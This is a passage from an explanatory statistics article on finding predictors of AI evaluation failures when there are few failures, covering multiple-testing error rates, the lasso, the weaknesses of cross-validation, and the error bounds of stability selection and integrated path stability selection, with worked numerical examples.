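# Screening many candidate predictors of AI failures from few incidents

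## Why do many candidates and few failures produce false leads?

Screening for predictors of failure means searching recorded features for ones that tend to accompany a bad outcome. AI evaluations suit this kind of search because every run (one recorded attempt by an AI system at a task) leaves a log, which an analyst can turn into hundreds of yes/no features, such as whether the system called a certain tool, repeated a command, or ran past a time limit. Serious failures are much scarcer, with perhaps a dozen in the whole record.

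Geneticists faced the same imbalance earlier. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Microarray Experiments* (Dudoit, Shaffer and Boldrick, 2003) discusses experiments in which researchers measured several thousand genes in about ten to a few hundred samples and asked which genes were associated with, for example, a type of tumour. Many of the methods for handling this problem were developed with such data in mind. *Stability selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2010) introduced one of them, which repeats a search on many random halves of the data and keeps only the features selected in a large share of them.

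A candidate predictor, or indicator, is a recorded feature that might be associated with failure. A null predictor is a candidate with no real association with failure. In a regression model, this means no association once the model includes the other candidates. A false positive is a null predictor that the search selects.

### Chance matches in an invented evaluation

Consider an invented example in which an evaluation team has n = 400 runs, of which d = 12 failed, and has recorded p = 300 yes/no indicators for each run. The team compares failures with successes on one indicator at a time and flags every difference that is significant at the 5% level, meaning that an indicator unrelated to failure would be flagged at most one time in twenty.

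If all 300 indicators are null, the team will flag up to 300 × 0.05 = 15 of them on average. The actual figure is a little lower because twelve failures can only split in whole numbers. If an indicator is present in exactly half of the runs, the test flags it when the failures split 10 to 2 or more unevenly in either direction, which happens by chance about 3.6% of the time. With 300 such indicators, the team gets about 11 flags. About five of those indicators will be present in at least 10 of the 12 failures but in only half of all runs, which would look like a finding to anyone reading the logs.

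When there are few failures, an indicator unrelated to failure can appear in all of them by chance. If such an indicator is present in half of all runs, the probability that it appears in all of 8 failures is about (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. Among 500 such indicators, about two will appear in every failure.

Correlation between indicators does not change these averages, but it makes false positives cluster. One evaluation can yield almost none and the next dozens, all suggesting roughly the same explanation.

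### Three ways to count the errors

Write R for the number of predictors a method selects and V for the number of those that are null. Dudoit and colleagues set out the standard error rates:

- The family-wise error rate is Pr(V ≥ 1), the probability of selecting at least one null predictor.
- The false discovery rate is the average of V/R, the share of selected predictors that are null, with the share set to zero when the method selects nothing.
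- The expected number of false positives, E(V), is the average of V over repeated studies. Its other name is the per-family error rate.

For any procedure, the false discovery rate is at most the family-wise error rate, which is at most the expected number of false positives, E(V). If a screen tests m₀ null predictors independently, each at level α, then E(V) = m₀α and the family-wise error rate is 1 − (1 − α)^m₀. With 300 null predictors tested at the 5% level, E(V) is 15 and at least one false positive is almost certain.

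The simplest way to hold the family-wise error rate at 5% is to divide the 5% equally among the 300 tests, which leaves each one a level of about 0.00017. That is a very demanding standard for twelve failures. Take an indicator present in half of the runs and in every one of the twelve failures. Chance alone would produce that pattern with probability of about 0.0002, so the indicator misses the cut, although no stronger evidence for it could exist in this record. (A rarer indicator that matched every failure would pass.)

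How strictly to limit false positives depends on how the list of candidates will be used. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, distinguish exploratory work, where later validation should catch false positives, from confirmatory work, which ends the research cycle and has no later check. The family-wise error rate is the natural choice for a final claim. According to *Graphical approaches for the control of generalized error rates*, regulatory guidelines require controlling it in confirmatory clinical trials.

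A shortlist for follow-up can tolerate some errors, so the choice is between controlling the false discovery rate and controlling E(V). The false discovery rate works well for long lists, but in a list of two, the false share can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Ramdas (2026) points out in *The stable false discovery rate* that one false discovery shifts the proportion more in a short list than in a long one. If an investigator follows up only the entries that share a theme, the false discovery rate among them may also exceed the level the method guarantees for the whole list, as Goeman and Solari note.

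E(V), the expected number of false positives, has neither difficulty. Dropping entries from a list cannot add false ones, and E(V) translates directly into effort because E(V) ≤ 1 means the team wastes at most one investigation on average. It seems the better fit for a shortlist drawn from a dozen failures, but it is a lenient standard. Testing each of 300 independent nulls at a level of 1/300 gives E(V) = 1 and about a 63% chance of at least one false positive.

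### Why ordinary regression fails

Testing indicators one at a time ignores their overlap. If two indicators record nearly the same event, both get a flag. Regression is the usual remedy, since it estimates each indicator's association with the outcome given all the others. For a yes/no outcome the standard form is logistic regression, which models the probability πᵢ that run i fails:

$$\log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_p x_{ip}$$

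Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if indicator j is present in run i and 0 otherwise. Maximum likelihood, the ordinary fitting method, picks the coefficients β that make the observed failures and successes most probable.

That works when there are many failures for each coefficient. The usual yardstick is events per variable, the number of failures divided by the number of candidate predictors. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction*, treat a study with 25 deaths and nine predictors, or 2.8 events per variable, as a hard case. The invented evaluation has 12/300 = 0.04. They also stress that the count must come before any selection. A team that tests 300 indicators, keeps the best three and reports four events per variable has hidden the other 297 from the reader without undoing their effect. (How many failures are enough is a separate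 and contested matter.)

A low ratio of failures to candidate predictors can cause exaggeration and separation. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations in which maximum likelihood overstated real associations, and did so more as events per variable fell. Separation occurs when some indicator or combination of indicators splits failures from successes perfectly. The likelihood then keeps rising as a coefficient grows, so no finite best estimate exists, and the software stops at some arbitrary large number.

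Separation can occur in ordinary data sets. An indicator present in 20 of the 400 runs has a slightly better than even chance of appearing in none of the 12 failures, and its absence from them is enough to send its coefficient towards minus infinity. Combinations of indicators make separation more likely, because a model with 300 coefficients can fit almost any pattern of 12 failures. Candès and Sur (2018) proved in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that the estimate stops existing abruptly as the ratio of predictors to observations rises. For large samples with normally distributed predictors, it fails to exist with probability one once the ratio passes a certain boundary. That boundary is never above one half, and the invented evaluation has a ratio of three quarters. The theorem does not strictly apply to the evaluation's yes/no indicators, because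 they are not normally distributed, but there is no reason to expect this difference to make the estimate exist.

### The lasso and its penalty

The lasso keeps the logistic model and charges a price for every coefficient. It chooses the β that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\log\pi_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\pi_i)\bigr]-\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|$$

where yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The first sum is the ordinary log-likelihood. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its weight. At λ = 0 the method reduces to ordinary logistic regression; at a large enough λ every coefficient except the intercept β₀ is zero.

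The absolute value is what produces exact zeros. Moving a coefficient away from zero costs λ per unit from the very first step, so the move pays only if the fit improves faster than that. The rate of improvement has a simple form: it is the number of failures among runs with the indicator, minus the number the current model predicts there. In the invented evaluation the model with no predictors gives every run a failure probability of 12/400 = 0.03. An indicator present in 200 runs should then accompany 6 failures. If it accompanies 10, the excess is 4, and the indicator can enter the model once λ drops below 4. (Software first rescales indicators to equal variance, which this arithmetic leaves out.)

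The lasso keeps coefficients finite and accounts for overlap, since an indicator has to explain failures that the selected ones have not already explained. But it cannot distinguish a real excess of 4 from a chance one, so the five or so null indicators that happen to match 10 of the 12 failures are among the strongest candidates for selection, along with any real predictor.

The lasso may keep one predictor from a highly correlated group more or less at random. The elastic net adds a second penalty, λ₂Σβⱼ², which tends to keep or drop such predictors together. Pavlou and colleagues simulated four true predictors of the outcome with pairwise correlations of 0.8, at three events per variable. The lasso selected all four in 30% of data sets, and the elastic net did so in 64%.

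### Cross-validation chooses too small a penalty

The result depends heavily on λ, which analysts commonly choose by cross-validation. The analyst divides the runs into, say, ten parts, fits the model on nine, measures how well it predicts the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. The analyst then chooses the λ with the lowest average prediction error.

The penalty λ controls both which predictors enter the model and how much their coefficients shrink. A λ large enough to keep null predictors out also shrinks the coefficients of the real ones, which makes predictions worse. Cross-validation therefore selects a smaller λ, which shrinks the real coefficients less but lets in null predictors with small coefficients that do little damage to the predictions. *Modified Cross-Validation for Penalized High-Dimensional Linear Regression Models* (Yu and Feng, 2013) shows that,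 for a continuous outcome and independent predictors, shrinkage adds roughly λ² to the measured error for every predictor in the model.

They then simulated 300 observations with 1,000 candidates, six of them real and strong. Over 100 repetitions, the lasso with ten-fold cross-validation never missed a real predictor, but it kept 35 false ones on average. The elastic net kept 55. After they corrected for the shrinkage and changed how they split the data, the lasso kept almost no false predictors. In a data set of 120 rats, their simpler correction reached the same prediction error with about 18 genes as ordinary cross-validation did with 60, so prediction error is a poor guide to which genes belong on the list.

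In a 2010 paper, Meinshausen and Bühlmann ran the same kind of check on 115 bacterial samples with 4,088 gene measurements each. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across samples, so any link between the shuffled genes and the outcome would be due to chance. The cross-validated lasso still selected 14 of the shuffled genes.

More data does not fix this. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) considers a single real predictor among a growing number of unrelated nulls. Even the λ that truly predicts best, which an analyst could find only by knowing the answer, selects the wrong set of predictors with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. A larger λ can recover the right set. *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models* (Lyu, Tai and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to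 finite samples and more general correlations, and proves that cross-validation converges on that best-predicting λ. Both proofs assume normally distributed data. The logistic lasso also uses λ both to select predictors and to shrink their coefficients, so it probably has the same problem.

With only a dozen failures, the choice of λ is also noisy. If the invented data were divided into ten parts, each would hold one or two failures, and a different random division could give quite a different λ. The error can also go in the opposite direction. In a small share of their simulated data sets with three events per variable, Pavlou and colleagues saw methods such as the lasso shrink every coefficient to zero or close to it.

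### Prediction, association and cause

Cross-validation is a good way to assess prediction, but a screen has a different purpose. In *On the uses and abuses of regression models*, Carlin and Moreno-Betancur (2023) complain that medical researchers routinely look for "important risk factors" without deciding what the factors should be important for. One of their examples is a study Carlin worked on, which used automatic selection to narrow a list of possible risk factors for asthma in 8,585 Tasmanian children.

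Three aims are easy to confuse here. The first is to predict how likely the next run is to fail, and any mix of indicators will do if the forecasts are good. The second is to find which features have any association with failure, given the other features. The third is causal: to estimate how the failure rate would change if someone changed a feature.

Suppose failed runs often contain the same command five times in a row. This repetition may predict failure very well, but if hard tasks cause both the repetition and the failure, blocking repeated commands will not prevent any failures. Or suppose that repetition does cause failures, and that hard tasks lead to failure mainly by causing repetition. A regression with both indicators will then give task difficulty a small coefficient, and the lasso may drop it, even though difficulty is the original cause. Reading each coefficient in such a model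 as the effect of its own variable is a common mistake called the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table where medical papers tend to print the coefficients. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, recommend describing such a coefficient only as an association conditional on that particular model.

Screening failure records serves the second aim. If an indicator makes the shortlist, the runs behind it are worth a closer look. To learn whether removing the feature would prevent failures, a team can change it deliberately and rerun the tasks. AI evaluators have this option far more often than doctors do.

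## How does stability selection work, and what does its error bound guarantee?

Screening requires a way to choose predictors that does not depend on prediction error. Stability selection does this by rerunning a base selector, which can be the lasso or any other method that picks predictors, on random halves of the data. Analysts had informally used resampling this way for years, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann added a bound on the average number of null predictors that the procedure selects.

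### The procedure

With the lasso as base selector, the analyst fixes two settings, q and τ, and then takes these steps:

1. Draw a half-sample, meaning a random half of the runs, without replacement. In the invented evaluation this gives 200 of the 400 runs and, on average, 6 of the 12 failures.
2. Fit the lasso to the half-sample, starting with a penalty so large that no candidate enters. Lower the penalty until q candidates have entered, and record which ones they are.
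3. Repeat the first two steps, typically 100 times.
4. For each candidate, compute its selection frequency, the share of half-samples in which the lasso picked it.
5. Report every candidate whose selection frequency is at least the threshold τ.

Each half-sample selects q candidates, so the selection frequencies of all candidates add up to q. At most q/τ candidates can therefore reach the threshold τ, which is 11 candidates when q = 10 and τ = 0.9.

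Meinshausen and Bühlmann describe a slightly more general version, in which the analyst chooses a range of penalties instead of a fixed number of picks. A candidate's score is its highest selection frequency at any penalty in the range, and q is the average number of candidates selected at one or more penalties in the range. The computing time is modest. They estimate that 100 half-samples take 3 to 5.5 times as long as ten-fold cross-validation.

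When failures are rare, a purely random half may contain very few of them. Shah and Samworth (2013), in *Variable selection with error control*, faced a milder form of this problem with a data set of 40 colon tumours and 22 normal tissue samples. They drew each half so that it kept the overall proportion of tumours. The theory still holds if its averages are taken over data sets with that same proportion. In the invented evaluation, this method would put exactly six failures in every half.

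In the bacterial data, where cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes, the four genes with the highest selection frequencies were all among the six that Meinshausen and Bühlmann had left unshuffled. That is encouraging, but a high frequency is not the probability that a candidate is real. All the half-samples come from the same record, so subsampling cannot remove a coincidence that runs through the whole record. If a null indicator is by chance present in 10 of the 12 failures, it will be present in about 5 of the 6 failures in a typical half, and the lasso may well select it most of the time. The theory limits how often such coincidences cause a null predictor to pass the threshold.

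### The original bound

For any threshold above one half, the theorem of Meinshausen and Bühlmann states that

$$E(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2\tau-1)\,p}$$

With p = 300 candidates and q = 10, the bound on the expected number of false positives is 100/(0.8 × 300) = 0.42 at τ = 0.9 and 0.67 at τ = 0.75. A team using the stricter threshold could therefore expect less than half a false positive per screen, on average over repeated studies. The formula does not include the number of failures, so having few of them does not by itself loosen the bound, but it does make real predictors harder to find.

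Besides independent runs, the theorem assumes two things. First, the null predictors are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would leave the joint distribution of the lasso's picks unchanged. The proof needs only a consequence of this, that every null has the same chance of selection from a half-sample. Second, the base selector does no worse than random guessing, meaning that the ratio of real to null predictors among its picks is, on average, at least the ratio among all the candidates. If 6 of 300 candidates are real, ten random picks contain 0.2 real predictors on average, so ten lasso picks must average at least that many.

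The second assumption looks easy to meet. Exchangeability is harder, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann themselves call it "perhaps stronger than we would wish". It holds if each null is independent of the outcome and of all the other candidates, or if the data are normally distributed and every null has the same correlations with the rest. Recorded features of AI runs will not meet either condition, because some are common and some rare, and some overlap heavily with the real predictors. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller note in *2D Stability Selection* (2026) that the bound does not apply to nulls that overlap in this way.

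In the discussion printed with the 2010 paper, the statistician Cun-Hui Zhang asked whether exchangeability could be tested at all. He also sketched a case where every null is a blend of all the real predictors and the lasso, picking fewer candidates than there are real predictors, would do worse than guessing. He urged caution because people with little statistical training were likely to use the inequality.

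Meinshausen and Bühlmann answered mainly with simulations. They took predictor values from two genetic data sets, so the correlations were real, and simulated outcomes from up to 12 randomly chosen predictors. Across 72 settings with 20 repetitions each, the number of false positives stayed close to or below the intended level, even though exchangeability very probably failed. (They give that level as 2.5, but the settings they report, q² = 0.8p and τ = 0.6, yield 4 by their own formula.) This makes the bound more believable for data like theirs, but their predictors and outcomes were continuous, which is quite different from having yes/no indicators and a dozen failures.

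### Why the bound holds

The proof works by pairing up the half-samples. Shah and Samworth build this pairing into the procedure by splitting the runs at random into two halves and using both, so 50 splits give 100 half-samples. They call these complementary pairs. The original theorem strictly applies only to frequencies computed over every possible half-sample, and there are 6,435 of those for just 15 runs. Using complementary pairs takes no extra computation, and the same bound then holds for any number of splits, even one.

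With τ = 0.9 and 50 pairs, a candidate that reaches the threshold is selected in at least 90 of the 100 halves and missed in at most 10. Those misses fall in at most 10 pairs, so the lasso must have selected the candidate in both halves of at least 40 of the 50 pairs, or 80%. For any threshold τ, the same counting gives a share of at least 2τ − 1.

The lasso is unlikely to pick the same null candidate in both halves of a pair. Let sⱼ be the selection probability of candidate j, the chance that the lasso picks it from a fresh sample of n/2 runs. The two halves share no runs, so if the runs are independent, the lasso picks j in both halves with probability sⱼ². For a null with a selection probability of 1/30, that is 1/900.

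The last step is Markov's inequality, which says that a quantity that is never negative and has average m reaches a level t with probability at most m/t. The quantity here is the share of pairs with a double pick. Its average is sⱼ² and the level is 2τ − 1, so

$$\Pr(\text{candidate } j \text{ is reported})\le\frac{s_j^2}{2\tau-1}$$

This holds for every candidate, real or null, without either of the two assumptions. Adding it up over the null predictors gives

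$$E(V)\le\frac{1}{2\tau-1}\sum_{j\ \text{null}}s_j^2$$

The selection probabilities of all p candidates average q/p. If the lasso does no worse than guessing, the nulls' selection probabilities average at most q/p. If the nulls are also exchangeable, each has a selection probability of at most q/p. There are at most p nulls, so the sum is at most p × (q/p)² = q²/p, and the original bound follows.

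When exchangeability fails, the sum can be much larger. Ten picks spread evenly over 300 nulls give a sum of 300 × (1/30)² = 1/3, but if the same ten nulls were picked every time, the sum would be 10. A less extreme case could easily arise in a real evaluation if 200 of the 300 indicators were so rare that the lasso never picked them. If the other 100 shared the ten picks evenly, each would have a selection probability of 1/10. The sum would then be 1, and the bound at τ = 0.9 would be 1.25 rather than 0.42. Adding features that have no chance of selection therefore lowers the formula's result without reducing the expected number of false selections. It would be better to drop such features before counting p, using a rule that ignores which runs failed.

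Each subsample holds half of the runs because two larger subsamples would have to overlap, which would break the squaring step in the argument. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2015), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, warn that the subsample size is therefore not a setting to tune, and that a larger subsample would need a new bound. The drawback is that each lasso fit uses about six failures instead of twelve.

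Independence between runs matters for the same reason. If an evaluation attempts each task five times, and attempts at the same task share features and tend to fail together, then splitting the attempts at random does not produce two independent samples. Splitting by task, so that all attempts at a task stay in the same half, would restore the argument. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggested a similar approach for time series, sampling whole blocks of observations, but had not tried it.

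### What is left without the two assumptions

Shah and Samworth drop both assumptions and pay for it by bounding something else. They choose a cut-off θ and consider all candidates whose selection probability is at most θ, whether these are null or not. Write L for this group. For τ above one half, they prove that

$$E(\text{members of } L \text{ reported})\le\frac{\theta}{2\tau-1}\times E(\text{members of } L \text{ picked from one half-sample})$$

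They usually choose θ = q/p, so L contains the candidates whose selection probability is average or below. In the running example, θ is 1/30 and the multiplier at τ = 0.9 is 1/24. The full procedure therefore selects, on average, at most 1/24 as many low-probability candidates as a single lasso fit to half the data.

A single fit picks at most q members of L on average, so the right-hand side is at most q²/((2τ − 1)p). This is the original formula and still gives 0.42, but it now limits the number of rarely picked candidates instead of the number of null predictors. On average, the procedure reports at most 0.42 candidates that the lasso would pick no more than one time in thirty from fresh data half the size of the original.

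The two quantities can differ in either direction. A null with a selection probability of one half lies outside L, so the bound does not count it. At τ = 0.9, the inequality for single candidates limits its chance of being reported only to 0.25/0.8, or 31%. For a null with a selection probability of 0.9, the inequality gives no limit. Conversely, a real but weak predictor with a selection probability of 2% belongs to L and counts as an error if the procedure reports it.

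Shah and Samworth regard this as the more honest target because the procedure can only work with what its base selector returns, and they doubt that a sharp division into signal and noise is helpful. Christian Hennig similarly argued in the 2010 discussion that hardly any coefficient in real data is exactly zero. Both points seem right, but someone with a shortlist to investigate still wants to know how many entries are null. A low selection probability is only a proxy for being null, and how good a proxy it is depends on the candidates.

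Stability selection offers no matching guarantee against missing predictors. Shah and Samworth do bound the number of candidates with a high selection probability that the procedure leaves out, but only for thresholds below one half, where the bound on wrongly reported candidates does not apply.

### Tighter bounds from the shape of the distribution

Markov's inequality is exact only if the share of pairs in which both halves pick the candidate is always either zero or exactly 2τ − 1. In simulations, Shah and Samworth found that for low-probability candidates this share is usually zero, and the probabilities of larger values fall smoothly. Ruling out this two-value case improves the bound a good deal.

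Their milder restriction is that the distribution is unimodal, meaning that it has a single peak. For B pairs, the bound on the number of low-probability candidates reported then becomes C × q²/p, where

$$C=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{2\,\bigl(2\tau-1-\frac{1}{2B}\bigr)} & \text{for } \tau \text{ up to } \tfrac34\\[2ex] \dfrac{4\,\bigl(1-\tau+\frac{1}{2B}\bigr)}{1+\frac1B} & \text{for } \tau \text{ above } \tfrac34\end{cases}$$

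The upper line does not apply all the way down to τ = ½, and both lines require θ to be below about 0.58. At τ = 0.9 with 50 pairs, C is 4 × 0.11/1.02 = 0.43, so the bound is 0.43 × 0.333 = 0.14, about a third of the original bound.

The stronger restriction is r-concavity, which also limits how slowly the tail of the distribution can fall. For a negative number r, a distribution f is r-concave if fʳ is a convex function. The requirement is stricter when r is closer to zero, and for very large negative r it demands little more than a single peak. Shah and Samworth use r = −½ for the share of double picks and r = −¼ for the selection frequency itself, because those values matched their simulations. The resulting bound has no formula, so they computed it numerically and published tables for 50 pairs of subsamples. The analyst looks up the entry for θ = q/p and τ and multiplies it by p. Unlike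 the other bounds, this one also works for thresholds below one half.

For p = 300, q = 10 and 50 pairs, the bounds compare as follows. The r-concave values are interpolations between table entries.

| Threshold τ | Original or assumption-free | Unimodal | r-concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

All these figures limit the number of reported candidates that have a low selection probability. To read them as limits on the number of null predictors reported, we must again assume exchangeability and that the selection procedure is no worse than random guessing.

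A tighter bound permits a lower threshold for the same error. In the colon data, with 1,908 genes, q = 8 and an error target of 0.5, Shah and Samworth selected an average of 1.1 genes with the original bound and 5.1 with the r-concave bound. Using the longer lists also improved classification of unseen samples.

How far to trust the r-concave bound is harder to say. The distribution in question describes what would happen over many fresh data sets, and one record gives a single value of it per candidate, so an analyst cannot check the shape directly. The support comes from simulation. Across several hundred settings, Shah and Samworth report one case where the shape assumption failed and the error exceeded its target, and there it was 1.034 against a target of 1. Later simulations by Hofner and colleagues found only a few violations. But the logistic models in the 2013 study had no intercept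 and symmetric predictors, which makes the two outcomes about equally common. Nobody should assume that the shape survives when a half-sample contains six failures among 200 runs. The unimodal bound asks for less and seems a reasonable compromise. (Integrated path stability selection, which averages over a range of penalties and which Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi (2026) build on in *Causal Stability Selection*, offers tighter bounds by another route.)

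### Choosing q, τ and the target

The original formula links three quantities, so any two of them determine the third. Writing E for the largest acceptable value of E(V),

$$\tau=\frac12\left(1+\frac{q^2}{pE}\right),\qquad q=\sqrt{(2\tau-1)\,pE}$$

For 300 candidates, q = 10 and a target of E = 1 give a threshold of τ = 0.67. Halving the target to 0.5 raises the threshold to 0.83. A target of 0.3 would need τ = 1.06, but τ cannot exceed 1, so the analyst would have to lower q. If the analyst instead fixes τ = 0.9 and E = 1, the bound gives q = 15.5, which rounds down to 15.

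The family-wise error rate is never larger than E(V), so the same formula can control it too. Setting E = 0.05 at τ = 0.9 gives q = 3.5, which is rounded down to 3, and the final list can then hold at most three predictors.

Hofner and colleagues recommend fixing the target and q, then solving for the threshold τ. If the target changes later, τ can be recalculated without rerunning the half-samples. They suggest a target between α and pα, where α is an ordinary significance level. With p = 300 candidates and α = 5%, that range runs from 0.05, which is strict family-wise control, to 15, which is no correction.

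q should be large enough for one half-sample's picks to include all the real predictors, but the bound grows with q². At τ = 0.9, the bound in the running example is 0.10 for q = 5 and 1.67 for q = 20. Shah and Samworth found the final list surprisingly insensitive to q as long as τ is adjusted with q to keep the error level fixed.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also claim that values of τ between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give very similar results. Two of their discussants found otherwise. Hui Zou simulated ten real predictors among 4,000 candidates with 200 observations, used correlation with the outcome as the base selector, and set q so that the bound was 1 at each threshold. The procedure found an average of 5.9 real predictors at τ = 0.6 but only 3.2 at τ = 0.9. The average number of false positives was already far below the bound at τ = 0.6, at 0.09, and fell to 0.01 at τ = 0.9. Raising the threshold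 therefore lost nearly half of the discoveries and prevented only 0.08 false positives on average.

Sylvia Richardson compared different settings on the bacterial gene data. The recommended settings of q = 57 and τ = 0.9 selected one gene, with an error bound of 1. Setting τ = 0.6 and q = 3.9 selected three genes, with a bound of 0.02. Selecting a fourth gene required relaxing the penalty so far that the bound rose to 3.8. Her figures show how much the settings can matter, but they don't justify choosing settings by their results, because the theorem assumes q and τ were fixed before anyone looked at the selection frequencies. The guarantee no longer holds if an analyst lowers τ until a favourite indicator passes.

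Rules that choose τ from the data raise the same issue. *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025) estimates the threshold, then uses the formula to find q for a given target. In hard problems the estimate can fall below one half, because even real predictors are picked less than half the time, and the original bound is then useless. Nouraie and colleagues set their threshold at the largest gap in the sorted frequencies and state that their error bound does not cover that rule.

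The number of half-samples matters less. Shah and Samworth use 50 pairs (100 half-samples) by default and caution that using more may violate the r-concave assumption. With 100 half-samples, a selection frequency near 0.9 still varies by about 0.03 between random seeds, so whether a candidate at the threshold is selected can depend on the seed.

### When candidates are few

The bound depends on q²/p, so it suits long lists of candidates. Each null must be unlikely to be picked, which requires many more candidates than picks. In the 2010 discussion, Tso-Jung Yen and Yu-Min Yen showed the problem with short lists, using a diabetes data set of 442 patients and ten candidates. They allowed two false positives, a fifth of the list. Over one plausible range of penalties, the lasso picked 4.57 candidates on average, and the formula then required a threshold of 1.022, which is impossible to reach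 because a selection frequency can't exceed 1. Meinshausen and Bühlmann replied that one should fix q beforehand at a value that gives a useful bound.

Hofner and colleagues ran into the same limit in an autism study with 57 candidates. They compared cells from 17 patients with autism spectrum disorder and 18 healthy controls. They put each person's cells into 384 small wells with different energy sources and measured with a dye how well the cells used each source. They wanted to know which amino acids the two groups' cells used differently. Their candidates were an overall group difference, the effects of 27 amino acids, the 27 differences in those effects between the groups, and two terms for variation between individuals. The base selector was boosting, which builds a model by repeatedly adding a small contribution from whichever candidate best explains the remaining error.

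The study set q = 10 and a target of one false positive. With 57 candidates, the assumption-free bound cannot fall below q²/p = 100/57 = 1.75 at any threshold, because 2τ − 1 cannot exceed 1. Meeting the target would require τ = 1.38. The study lists τ = 1 as the threshold without shape assumptions, which is the strictest one available but does not meet the target. A typical candidate has a selection probability of 10/57, or 18%, and so about a 3% chance of a double pick, which adds up to 1.75 expected double picks over the 57 candidates.

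Under the shape assumptions, the analysis could meet the target with a usable threshold of 0.87 (unimodality) or 0.69 (r-concavity). Boosting selected tyrosine, tryptophan, leucine and arginine in every half-sample and valine in 97% of them. Only the first four would pass at τ = 1, while all five pass at 0.87. Hofner and colleagues chose these five, also citing the sharp drop in selection frequency after valine.

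A smaller q would have avoided the difficulty. With q = 7, the formula reaches the target of 1 at τ = 0.93 without any shape assumption, although the frequencies would also have changed somewhat. Exchangeability is also hard to believe in this study because the candidates were so different. For example, an overall group difference and a term for individual variation needn't have the same selection probability, even if both are null. The tryptophan finding agrees with an earlier analysis that used another method, but that analysis used the same cells. Stronger support comes from gene sequencing in a larger group of 107 patients, 17 of whom carried potentially harmful mutations in genes for the proteins that transport large amino acids into cells.

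## Which methods detect more predictors at the same error rate?

As in Zou's simulation, stability selection often makes far fewer errors than its bound allows, and misses real predictors as a result. In *Integrated Path Stability Selection*, Melikechi and Miller (2025) simulated 200 observations of 1,000 independent candidates, 20 of them real, with a continuous outcome in which the signal was twice as strong as the noise. Over 100 such data sets, stability selection usually selected no null predictors but found few of the 20 real ones, whether it used the original, unimodal or r-concave bound. The lasso with cross-validation found about 18 of the 20, but also selected more than 65 null predictors.

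The caution comes from using the bound to choose the settings. If the bound is 1 when the true average is 0.05, an analyst with a target of 1 has to stop at a large penalty, before many of the real predictors stand out from the nulls. A tighter bound would allow smaller penalties and longer lists for the same target.

### Averaging over penalties

Integrated path stability selection, or IPSS, uses the same half-samples and selection frequencies but does not take each candidate's highest frequency as its score. It first transforms the frequency x at each penalty,

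$$f(x)=\begin{cases}(2x-1)^m & \text{if } x\ge \tfrac12\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and then averages f over all penalties in the range. Melikechi and Miller use m = 2 (the quadratic version) and m = 3 (the cubic version). A frequency of 0.9 contributes 0.64 to the quadratic average and 0.51 to the cubic one, while a frequency of 0.6 contributes only 0.04 and 0.008. A candidate therefore scores well if the base selector picks it in a large majority of half-samples over a good part of the range.

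The analyst reports every candidate whose score is at least some cut-off c. Write q for the average number of picks per half-sample at a given penalty, and B for the number of complementary pairs. The bound for the quadratic version is

$$E(V)\le\frac1c\;\underset{\text{penalties}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{q^2}{Bp}+\frac{(B-1)\,q^4}{B\,p^3}\right]$$

and for the cubic version it is

$$E(V)\le\frac1c\;\underset{\text{penalties}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{q^2}{B^2p}+\frac{3(B-1)\,q^4}{B^2p^3}+\frac{(B-1)(B-2)\,q^6}{B^2p^5}\right]$$

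Both bounds are much tighter than the original when q is small compared with p, because the q²/p term is divided by B or B² and the other terms contain higher powers of q/p.

The proof starts from the counting argument behind the original bound. If a candidate has selection frequency x, the lasso selects it in both halves of at least a share 2x − 1 of the pairs. Call each such pair a double pick for that candidate, and let D be the actual share of double picks. The transformed frequency is at most Dᵐ, so Markov's inequality can use the average of Dᵐ instead of the average of D. For m = 2, D² is the share of the B² ways to choose two pairs, with repeats allowed, in which both are double picks. In B of these choices the two pairs are the same, and the probability that this pair is a double pick for a null is at most (q/p)². In the others, the theorem assumes that the probability that both pairs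 are double picks for a null is at most (q/p)⁴. Multiplying by the p candidates gives the quadratic bound.

The effect is easiest to see at a single penalty. The table uses p = 300 candidates, 50 pairs and a required selection frequency of 0.9, which corresponds to c = 0.64 or c = 0.512.

| Criterion | Bound on E(V) when q = 10 | Largest whole q with a bound of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 15 |
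| Quadratic | 0.011 | 58 |
| Cubic | 0.0003 | 96 |

Melikechi and Miller extend the range towards smaller penalties until the average in the bound reaches 0.05, then divide that average by the target number of false positives to get c. With a target of one, c is about 0.05. In the cubic version, a candidate with a frequency of 0.9 over a tenth of the range and below one half elsewhere scores 0.051, just above c, and passes.

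The same calculation gives each candidate an "efp score" (for expected false positives), which is the lowest target at which the method would select it. An analyst who fixed a target of 1 in advance reports every candidate with an efp score of at most 1. Dividing a candidate's efp score by its rank gives a rough limit on the false discovery rate of the list down to that candidate. For example, if the third candidate has an efp score of 0.6, the limit for the top three is about 20%. This approximation assumes there are many candidates.

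### The assumption behind the tighter bounds

Surprisingly, the lasso could pick 96 of 300 candidates from each half-sample and still leave at most one null on the final list. This result requires more than the original theorem's assumptions of exchangeability and better-than-guessing selection.

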